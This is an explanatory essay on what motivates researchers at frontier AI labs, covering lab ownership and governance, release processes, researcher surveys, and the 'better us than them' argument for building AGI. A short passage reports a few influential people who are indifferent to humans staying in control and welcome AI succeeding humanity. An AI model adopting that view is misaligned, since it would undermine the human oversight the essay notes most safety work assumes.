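# What motivates researchers at frontier AI labs, and how their incentives affect safety and release decisions

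## Who do researchers at frontier AI labs work for?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many researchers at these labs have firm views on what advanced AI is for and how dangerous it may become. They are also employees. Executives set their priorities, boards appoint the executives, and part of a researcher's pay usually depends on the company's share value. All of this can affect whether a lab tests a model thoroughly, holds it back or releases it early.

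### What the labs are trying to build

Several labs aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. *New Survey*, a 2023 summary of expert opinion on AI safety practices by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, uses a similarly broad definition and names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies whose stated goal is to build AGI. OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft may have agreed on a cruder test for their contract, a product that generates $100 billion in profits. A very capable system that sold badly could meet OpenAI's own definition but fail the contract's test.

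The mission statements are even looser. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company exists to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." Read literally, that mission doesn't require an organisation to build AGI, but OpenAI pursues it by developing and selling highly capable systems. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives its legal purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity." Elsewhere Anthropic describes its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI," and neither wording mentions AGI.

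Google DeepMind describes its mission as building AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that the company wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated goal of understanding the universe. Schuett and colleagues counted Meta as an AGI lab because it did similar research, regardless of its stated goal.

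### Who works there

Capabilities researchers design and run the training that enables models to do more. Safety researchers look for ways a model could cause harm or act against its developers' intentions, and try to prevent them. Product engineers turn a trained model into a chatbot, a programming tool or a service that other businesses pay to use. Policy staff deal with governments and help write the rules for customers.

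Safety work is split among several jobs. When OpenAI's board set up a safety committee in 2024, the company had separate heads of preparedness (measuring dangerous capabilities), safety systems, alignment science (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) and security. In an update for an international AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write usage policies, monitor how people use the models, act against abuse and pass what they learn back to the researchers. Someone on a platform safety team may spend the day on fraud and spam and have little to do with the long-term risks in the mission statement.

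Safety work and capabilities work can also be hard to separate. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The technique began as a way to make models follow human wishes, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell as products.

Few of these employees could train a frontier model. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic has more than 5,000 staff. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded the company in 2021. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, then the largest language model of its kind, had 31 authors. Today's training runs are far larger and need more people, and the labs do not publish how many of their staff could lead one. The number is probably a small fraction of the total, which would give those people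 more bargaining power than their job titles suggest.

### Who owns the labs and who can overrule a researcher

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board, the board appoints the chief executive, and the chief executive and the managers below can overrule any researcher. OpenAI and Anthropic have changed the top of this structure. Both are public benefit corporations, which, as The Fletcher School explains, must consider interests beyond those of their shareholders. At each company, a separate body with a duty to the mission also chooses some or all of the directors.

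At OpenAI that body is a nonprofit, which began in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The chair of the board announced the present structure on 28 October 2025 in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group, because it alone appoints every director and can replace them at any time. It has this control even though it held only 26% of the shares when the deal closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and investors and current and former employees held the other 47%.

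The Foundation, however, has a financial stake in the company it oversees. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the stake's value at the end of 2025. The Foundation also has a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The more the company is worth, the more the Foundation can spend on its charitable work.

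The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions on safety decisions before they let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, is that directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. One weakness of this design, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out, was that the boards of the Foundation and the business were almost identical and their members largely deferred to Sam Altman, the chief executive, who sits on both. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation has since added Christiano to its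 board and to the committee, and he attends meetings of the business's board as a non-voting observer.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share entitles its holder to any profit. The public can buy ordinary shares, but together these can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote.

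*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four of the five trustee seats were filled in October, by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven still at the company, whereas the Trust's share has no end date. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. By the filing's figures, the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company, so their voting power is about five times their economic stake.

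Anthropic's other employees receive shares that carry votes only on certain matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. An Anthropic researcher therefore has a small formal say in who governs the company, but no individual power over a model.

Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them, but an investor with no say over the board can still make growth a condition of its funding. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

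Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main rivals, outright. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in 2023. Google DeepMind's researchers answer to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who answers to Alphabet's management. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Zuckerberg has the same kind of control at Meta, where he is chief executive and chairman.

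xAI has changed hands most recently. It is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which listed in June 2026. Musk holds 84% of SpaceX's votes, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The parent may soon change again: Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, reported in October that SpaceX and Musk's car company, Tesla, had formed board committees to explore a merger. Parekh estimates that Musk could hold about 74% of the votes in the combined company. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, no outside trust or foundation chooses the directors. A researcher who objects to a decision there can appeal up a single chain of managers, and it ends with one or two founders.

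Researchers are often part-owners too, because their pay includes equity, meaning shares or similar claims on the company's value. Equity typically vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years, so a person who leaves early gives some of it up. Staff of a private company can turn shares into cash through an arranged sale called a tender offer. Tender offers matter less once a company lists, because staff can then sell on the open market, usually after a waiting period. OpenAI is still private. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially in June 2026 for a listing, without fixing a date. Parekh expects the listing in 2027.

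### From a training run to a public release

Senior executives decide which large training runs go ahead, because each run ties up chips that the company could use for other experiments or for paying customers. Researchers then have wide discretion in choosing the data and methods for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other material, and for post-training, which turns the result into a usable assistant or agent.

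Labs start testing a model while it is still in development. Most frontier labs have a safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, for example by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

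Staff run these tests, but they do not decide what the company does with the results. At OpenAI the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders that may recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership then makes the final decision and may reject the advice. For major releases, leadership also briefs the Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations, and the committee could then use its power to stop the launch. OpenAI applied the top rating for the first time in September 2026, to the model Astra, which meant stronger safeguards for the release. *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

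Anthropic relies more on written argument. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes Risk Reports that set out how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits of training or deploying them justify the risk. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed the Trust to request outside review of these reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. These powers do not include a say over the release itself.

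The policy used to contain a firmer promise. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

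A release decision covers whether and when a model becomes available, who can use it, and with what safeguards. A lab can offer a model to a few trusted customers, sell access through its own servers, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Executives choose among these options, and product teams carry out the launch. Afterwards, safety staff monitor use and can block abusive customers. The lab can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

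### Wants, rewards and conduct

Debates about the labs often confuse what a researcher wants, what the company rewards and what the company does. The survey by Schuett and colleagues is easy to misread in this way because it measured opinions about what labs should do. They asked experts from AGI labs, universities and civil society whether labs should adopt each of 50 safety and governance practices, such as outside audits before release and a pause in training if a model proves sufficiently dangerous. On a scale from −2 to 2, average support was 1.54 among lab respondents and 1.16 among academics.

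This is evidence of what some staff think, and it doesn't show that the labs are more careful than their critics suppose. Schuett and colleagues chose 92 people for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, and 51 replied. The results could easily reflect a selection effect, meaning they depend on who joins, stays or answers. A capabilities researcher or a product manager at the same company might have answered differently.

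The answers also don't show what happens to an employee who acts on them. A safety researcher may sincerely want to delay a launch for another month of tests while holding equity that gains value if the launch goes well and working for a manager whose promotion depends on shipping. Pay, promotions, and who gets staff and computing power are the evidence of what a company rewards. Release dates, test reports and the safeguards in place at launch show what it does. A lab full of worried people can still release a model early, and a regulator or large customer can get a model held back even when the lab's staff care mostly about money or scientific curiosity.

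## Do the people who build frontier models want to build AGI?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are openly trying to build AGI, and many of the people who work there probably want to build it too. But being motivated by AGI can mean several things, which surveys rarely separate. Researchers may have joined a lab because it was trying to build AGI. They may do daily work that contributes to AGI, such as developing new training methods, whatever their reason for taking the job. They may also give something up for AGI, such as a higher salary or a university career.

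One person can fit some of these descriptions and not others. An engineer who joined for the money may spend every day on methods the lab expects to lead to AGI. Someone who moved across the world to work on AGI may spend the year making a chatbot cheaper to run because the company needs it.

Giving something up is the most convincing evidence of a strong motive because it is harder than answering a questionnaire, but people can still do it for mixed reasons. The seven people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic gave up jobs at a leading lab. Former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive.

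Wanting AGI is also different from expecting it, since a researcher can be sure that AGI is coming and wish that it weren't. Most surveys of AI researchers collect forecasts, such as the year when machines will outperform people or the chance of a catastrophe, so they reveal little about what the researchers hope for.

### AI researchers in general

Most AI researchers work outside the frontier labs, and few of them describe their goal as building an intelligent machine. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* between November 2024 and January 2025, recruiting through mailing lists and social media. They received 303 complete responses from people in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. Respondents could choose several goals from a list. The most common choices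 were adding to scientific knowledge (72.5%) and creating practically useful technology (58.1%). Only 16.2% chose creating intelligent technology.

Højer and colleagues warn that even 16.2% may be too high, because people who find the idea of intelligence interesting were more likely to answer a survey about it. But the figure may be too low for the labs, since 240 respondents worked or studied at universities and only 59 worked in industry, which includes many companies that will never train a frontier model. The wording may also have lowered it, because a person who hopes to build AGI but dislikes calling machines intelligent could have ticked "useful technology" instead.

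The respondents who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely than the others to think that existing language models were intelligent, a view that 29% of the whole sample held. A single survey can't show whether people pursue machine intelligence because they think it is within reach, or come to think so after years of pursuing it. About 56% of students called current systems intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a lab that mostly hires young researchers will have a larger share of people who think current systems are intelligent than a typical university department, even if nobody changes their mind after joining.

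When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, gave its members a starker choice, 77% of the 475 respondents gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly (cited in O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Many lab researchers would reject the choice. OpenAI's stated aim is AGI that benefits everyone, so a researcher there could sincerely pick the acceptable balance and still work towards AGI. The 23% includes only those who would put AGI first, and others may want it too.

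In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. People who think this have little reason to make AGI their goal, even if they would like to see it.

O'Donovan and colleagues also ran a much larger survey of their own in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses. Their response rate of 7.6% includes people who started the questionnaire but didn't finish it. Only 5.3% of those contacted finished. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

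When O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% of respondents agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. The questionnaire did not define AGI, so some respondents may have had a good office assistant in mind and others a machine that outthinks everyone. Respondents who considered AGI inevitable were significantly more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask them why, but some may like the idea of AGI, and others may think that if somebody is going to build it, their own country or employer should get there first.

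Taking AGI seriously seems to make people both more eager and more afraid. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk (the danger that AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future) or the difficulty of controlling AI as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable. In the second group, 10% worried most about hype.

Across the whole sample, only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. The question asked for one worry, so people who chose another, such as misinformation, may still take extinction seriously. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked a different question, and 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

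Field also asked when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options ranged from "never" to "as fast as possible." He emailed 1,090 people and 111 replied, about two-thirds of them academics. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon," while respondents from industry were more divided. Only about 18 respondents worked in industry, so the figure of 36 that Field gives for those who preferred rapid development is presumably a percentage, which would be six or seven people. The industry sample is too small to support conclusions about the labs.

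In Field's survey, respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people can always turn an AI off if it behaves badly, with an average score of 3.4 out of 5. Those who never wanted AGI built averaged 1.8. People who wanted to move quickly also tended to see AI as a tool without goals of its own. They thought the danger was small, so they did not think they were risking anyone's life. Safety researchers wanted to wait, perhaps partly because they were more confident than academics or industry respondents that existing methods could produce AGI.

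Some AI scientists are both enthusiastic and worried about the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share who were simply positive. It is therefore unsurprising that some people in the labs build the technology despite fearing it.

Industry researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey did not differ greatly from academics. They were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and somewhat more worried about hype and jobs. 43% of industry researchers and 47% of academics thought AI companies should need explicit permission to train on people's work. But the industry researchers could work for any company whose staff post papers, and the survey excluded frontier lab employees who publish nothing.

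All these answers predate most of the advances of 2025 and 2026, so a researcher who doubted in 2024 that language models could lead to AGI may well have changed their mind since.

### People inside the labs

As far as is known, nobody has asked a random sample of frontier lab staff why they do their work. Schuett and colleagues surveyed lab employees, among others, but did not ask about their motives.

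Anthropic has published newer and larger figures about its own employees in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compares their expectations with those of American adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs.

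*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, describes the method in more detail. Anthropic polled its staff from 9 to 12 August 2026, and 1,334 people from all departments answered. The company had more than 5,000 employees by November, so the respondents were probably somewhat more than a quarter of the workforce. Staff could skip questions but could not answer "don't know." The American adults could answer "don't know," and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out of the percentages.

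The two surveys therefore differ in ways that could affect the comparison, but a 52-point gap is too large for the missing "don't know" option alone to explain. Anthropic employees do seem to expect much faster progress than the public does. This fits poorly with a theory O'Donovan and colleagues favour, that the people closest to a technology tend to be the least certain about it. Anthropic's staff work with frontier models every day, and most of them gave the same confident answer about the speed of progress.

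Motives are harder to infer from these expectations. The respondents included lawyers, recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers, and they were not asked whether they wanted their predictions to come true. An employee who expects AI to do most of their job by 2030 might be delighted, resigned or worried about losing their income. Anthropic also ran the poll itself and published the results about five weeks before it sold shares to the public, when it had good reason to want investors to expect rapid progress.

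The Washington Post's 2026 interviews with more than a dozen people who know Anthropic, including current and former staff, suggest that many employees feel a strong sense of purpose. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), employees believe that they and their very able colleagues are protecting humanity, and that no work is more pressing. They also treat it as obvious that AI will surpass humans. They describe their purpose more as making sure that AGI goes well than as building it for its own sake, though in practice the company does both by training frontier models.

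In an internal memo in 2022, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AGI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it at 20% to 30%. Most of Field's respondents who wanted AGI soon thought it would be easy to control. Amodei didn't think so but went ahead anyway, partly on the argument that a careful company should be at the front.

OpenAI employees have described a more ordinary workplace. In 2022 a researcher there published an account of the company, after Altman and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had read a draft. About half of the staff were researchers, and most of those worked on capabilities. A minority of employees would have named reducing existential risk as their main reason for joining, but significantly more would have named reducing risk of some kind, or another of the public-spirited aims in OpenAI's charter. Capabilities researchers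 varied widely in their views. Some thought AGI was too far away to worry about yet, and others supported safety work but considered it somebody else's speciality.

These were one employee's impressions, and two senior executives read the draft, which could have affected what it contained. The author added a note in 2026 that many of the claims no longer held, so the account is useful mainly as history. Even when OpenAI was much smaller, before ChatGPT made it famous, people had joined for different reasons.

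Another OpenAI researcher has since gone further, arguing that most colleagues have no strong beliefs about where their work is leading because most people see their work as just a job. They avoid projects they think are hopeless and like working on whatever is exciting, but they also care about money, pleasant colleagues and their families. A company that roughly doubles in size every year, as OpenAI has, would struggle to give everyone the same convictions even if it tried.

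This account and Anthropic's survey can both be accurate. Someone can predict that AI will make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and then not think about it while working. The two companies may also have attracted different people. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and many came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and ranks AI among the most neglected dangers. People with those backgrounds usually have strong opinions about AGI before they join.

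### The reasons they give

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers the AI industry in San Francisco, has asked lab researchers about their motives at greater length than any of the surveys. Sun interviewed researchers from the frontier labs off the record, for about an hour each, about their broad views on AI. Some were friends or acquaintances and others were strangers. 80,000 Hours (2026) published a long interview with Sun about the findings, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*.

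Outsiders cannot check Sun's off-the-record interviews, and a journalist's friends are not a representative sample of the industry. But anonymous researchers have less reason to repeat their company's mission statement, and their answers were often bleak. When Sun asked what advice they would give a 17-year-old with average grades, almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea. They expected AI to eliminate a great many jobs within a few years and thought young people would suffer most.

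Many of the researchers carried on partly because they believed that if AI goes well, it will cure diseases and make everyone rich enough to live a life of leisure, and that this would justify the harm along the way. Anthropic's survey suggests that such hopes are common at Anthropic too. Park reports that when Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median employee's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the median US adult. Someone who expects such a boom would understandably want to help bring it about. However, the model does not show who would receive the money, and staff who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

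Another common belief was that somebody will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) regardless of what any one researcher does. On this view, refusing to work on it achieves nothing, and the best way to influence the result is to work at the frontier. Sun heard something similar in China, where people's support for AI seemed to come less from optimism than from a sense that progress will happen anyway and they had better keep up.

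The researchers think their work makes little difference to whether superintelligence arrives but a real difference to how it turns out. Both could be true, but the first is in some tension with Sun's point that very few people have the skills to build a frontier model, which is why labs pay them so much. If the skills are that scarce, a few hundred researchers who decided to stop could plausibly delay superintelligence, and each of them has more influence over the timing than the word "inevitable" suggests.

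Some researchers also wanted to protect themselves and their families. They talked about a "permanent underclass," meaning people who own nothing of value when AI takes over most work and can never catch up. For someone who believes this will happen, a large salary and shares are a kind of insurance. This fear also strengthens the AI industry, because researchers who expect mass unemployment have a reason to earn as much as possible before it comes, and the labs trying to automate the work pay the most.

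A smaller group didn't mind whether humans stayed in charge. At a conference workshop, one man told Sun that other people there worried about what would happen to humans after AGI, but that his own worry was "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", by which he meant humans. Another man said he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what happened to people next year. Sun describes both men as influential in the AI world but doesn't say where they worked, and doesn't think their view is common inside the labs.

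A few people have defended a similar position in public. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who used to work for DeepMind, argued in a 2023 talk that humanity should prepare for AI to succeed it rather than resist. Nobody has counted how many lab employees agree. Even a few could matter if they held senior positions, because most safety work assumes that people should remain in control.

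Scientists often mention curiosity as a motive, though it hardly appears among those that 80,000 Hours lists from Sun's interviews. In 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, why he carried on if he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Hinton, who was then working at Google, replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." Raffi Khatchadourian reported the exchange in The New Yorker. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

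For Hassabis, curiosity and AGI go together. He has described DeepMind's original plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, and he often talks about AI as a tool for answering basic questions about the universe. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Other researchers may be just as curious about why a training method works and never think about AGI. They could still end up at a frontier lab because the largest computers are there. Of Højer and colleagues' respondents, 72.5% said they wanted to add to scientific knowledge. Researchers can pursue that goal at a frontier lab at least as well as at a university, if they don't mind keeping some of the results secret.

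People seldom admit that status motivates them, so an observer such as Sun is better placed to see it. In Silicon Valley, "doomer" has become an insult for anyone who wants to slow down, and young people can win admiration by founding a company that promises to automate all human labour. Sun thinks this steers some of them away from safety work and towards capabilities. Technical safety research has suffered less, partly because famous scientists such as Hinton have made it respectable. Sun offers no figures for any of this, and it would be hard to separate the effect of status from that of salaries, since the admired jobs are often the best paid.

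These motives matter for safety because they affect how willing people are to delay a release. Two people can agree completely about how dangerous a model is and still disagree about when to release it. A curious scientist loses little if a lab waits three months, and may even enjoy the extra time to study the model. A researcher who hopes to cure diseases may feel that people will die because of each month of delay. Someone saving for a world without jobs has money at stake, and someone who thinks a rival will build the same thing anyway may see no point in waiting.

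### Who ends up in the sample

A selection effect could produce many of these results without anybody changing their mind. People who think AI is mostly hype seldom apply to Anthropic, and some people who think it will kill everyone refuse to work for any lab. Others join and then leave. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns, and by November was speaking to protesters outside the company's headquarters. Any later staff survey won't include Coxon's opinion, so the remaining employees will look more comfortable with the company's direction on average, even if each is as worried as before.

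The labs' publicity adds to this. Sun says that for about five years the labs talked a lot about the dangers of AI to attract talented staff and investors. That message would appeal to people who already believed that AI was about to transform the world. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic also screened recruits with a "culture interview," even for back-office jobs.

Experience can change people's views as well. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of Anthropic staff said AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Park notes that Sacher and colleagues attribute the difference in expectations largely to this difference in experience. This is reasonable, because someone who watches a model finish a day's work in a morning will probably expect more from the next one. The OpenAI researcher who described the company in 2022 also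 knew colleagues who began to care about existential risk only after joining. But people who expected rapid progress were surely more likely to join Anthropic, and a four-day poll cannot show how much of the gap existed before they joined.

People also tend to give answers that make them look good. Most would rather say they work at a lab to cure cancer than to earn a high salary, particularly when their employer is asking. An anonymous interview reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it, because people also like to think well of themselves. Surveys and interviews therefore probably understate the importance of money and status, though nobody knows by how much.

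A lab could find out more at little cost. It has a complete list of its staff, so it could draw a random sample and pay an outside organisation to collect their answers in confidence. It could ask new recruits in their first week why they came, ask them again two years later, and put the same questions to those who had since left. The most revealing questions would be about choices people had actually made, such as which offers they had turned down and whether they had ever asked to move to or from safety work.

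## Does "better us than them" justify building it?

Anthropic justifies its existence with much the same argument Sun heard from many lab researchers. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company describes its position as "a calculated bet". Anthropic thinks that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

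In full, the argument goes like this:

1. AGI could be catastrophic, and the care its developers take affects whether it is.
2. Somebody will build it soon, whatever we do.
3. Our taking part does little to bring it forward.
4. We would build it more safely than the people who would otherwise be in our place.
5. If we are ahead, we will use our position to make the result safer, either by spending time on precautions or by influencing other developers and governments.
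6. So we should help to build it.

"Us" can mean a researcher choosing a job or a company choosing a strategy, and the argument may work for only one of them. A single researcher hardly affects how soon AGI arrives, for example, but a new lab with billions of dollars might.

Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier with what he calls a "race to the top." According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report, he expects leading developers' safety advances to spread eventually to other companies. The title of Afifi-Sabet (2026), *'Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant'*, comes from Amodei's description of the AI industry's dilemma. A race to the top would offer a way out, because a company could stay relevant while making good behaviour normal.

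### Will somebody build it anyway?

"Better us than them" excuses a lab's participation only if AGI would arrive at about the same time, and in conditions no safer, without that lab. About half of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed thought AGI was inevitable, but it could be inevitable and still arrive five years later if one lab dropped out, and safety researchers could do a lot in that time.

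The argument assumes that frontier AI would be built even if the lab making the argument stopped. That is plausible for any one lab, because several companies, in more than one country, have the necessary money, chips and methods, and a lab that closed would lose its customers and many of its staff to rivals. It is much less plausible for all the labs together, because each points to the others as the reason it can't stop.

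In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the case for racing that treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They argue that defenders of this view overestimate the benefits of winning, and that a side that races makes its opponent more likely to race too. If they are right, a lab can't treat its rivals' speed as fixed, because that speed depends partly on its own.

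People can also be wrong about how close a rival is. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein, whose letter to President Roosevelt helped start the American effort, told Newsweek in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb."

Some of the rivals say they would like to slow down. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called it risky to race towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build improved versions of themselves. He favoured both voluntary steps to slow the pace and binding rules for all the companies. This is easy to say, and OpenAI has kept building. But if the leaders of two rival labs both want to slow down, the obstacle is the lack of an agreement, which people can sometimes fix.

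### Does one more researcher or lab speed it up?

One forum commenter argued that a worried researcher might as well accept a job at a lab, because the lab will otherwise hire somebody who may be slightly less skilled and much less worried. The comment appeared in the discussion of Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay that urges people not to work at the labs, even on safety. The commenter thought worried people should probably take capabilities jobs as well, because capabilities staff may see projects that a lab hides from its safety team, and because managers find it harder to dismiss an engineer's fears than those of someone whose job is to look for risks.

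This argument from replaceability has two weaknesses. A lab makes someone an offer because it expects that person to do better work than the next candidate. The next candidate may also well go to another lab, in which case the industry as a whole gains a researcher.

Replaceability also reduces the good a person can do. If someone else would have done the same safety research, the worried researcher deserves as little credit for it as blame for advancing capabilities. The "better us than them" argument works best for someone who does the same technical work as the next candidate but would behave differently at an important moment, perhaps by refusing to approve a test result. Such a person is most useful where few colleagues would do the same, but worried researchers have tended to gather at Anthropic, where they are most common.

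Ellen's objections apply even to people who join a safety team. Techniques for controlling models also make them easier to sell, and research into dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for new ones. A respectable safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic people and reassure politicians. Managers can reassign safety staff to product work. Ellen also thinks that working long hours among people with the same employer and similar pay harms a researcher's judgement.

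80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, disagreed. It replied that it advertised jobs at labs, including jobs outside safety, because they could be the best step for some of its readers. Its guide was more cautious and told readers to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm. Ellen answered that many people apply straight from the job advert without reading the guide.

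The kind of job seems to matter more than either side's general rule. Someone who designs tests for dangerous capabilities probably does little to speed up AGI, while someone who makes large training runs cheaper speeds it up directly. Many jobs are harder to classify. Improving a model's character, for example, could make it both less dangerous and more attractive as a product. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he left a grant-making organisation, where he had led research on how soon transformative AI might come and how dangerous it might be, to help design Claude's character. He had earlier put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%.

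A new lab has a larger effect than a new employee. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without the rivalry between the two companies. This can't be tested, but Zarkesh (2026), a former Anthropic researcher, agrees in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the company significantly accelerated the race. Zarkesh thinks it did so by advancing the frontier and by pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also unintentionally helped Chinese developers, who could train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's, a method called distillation.

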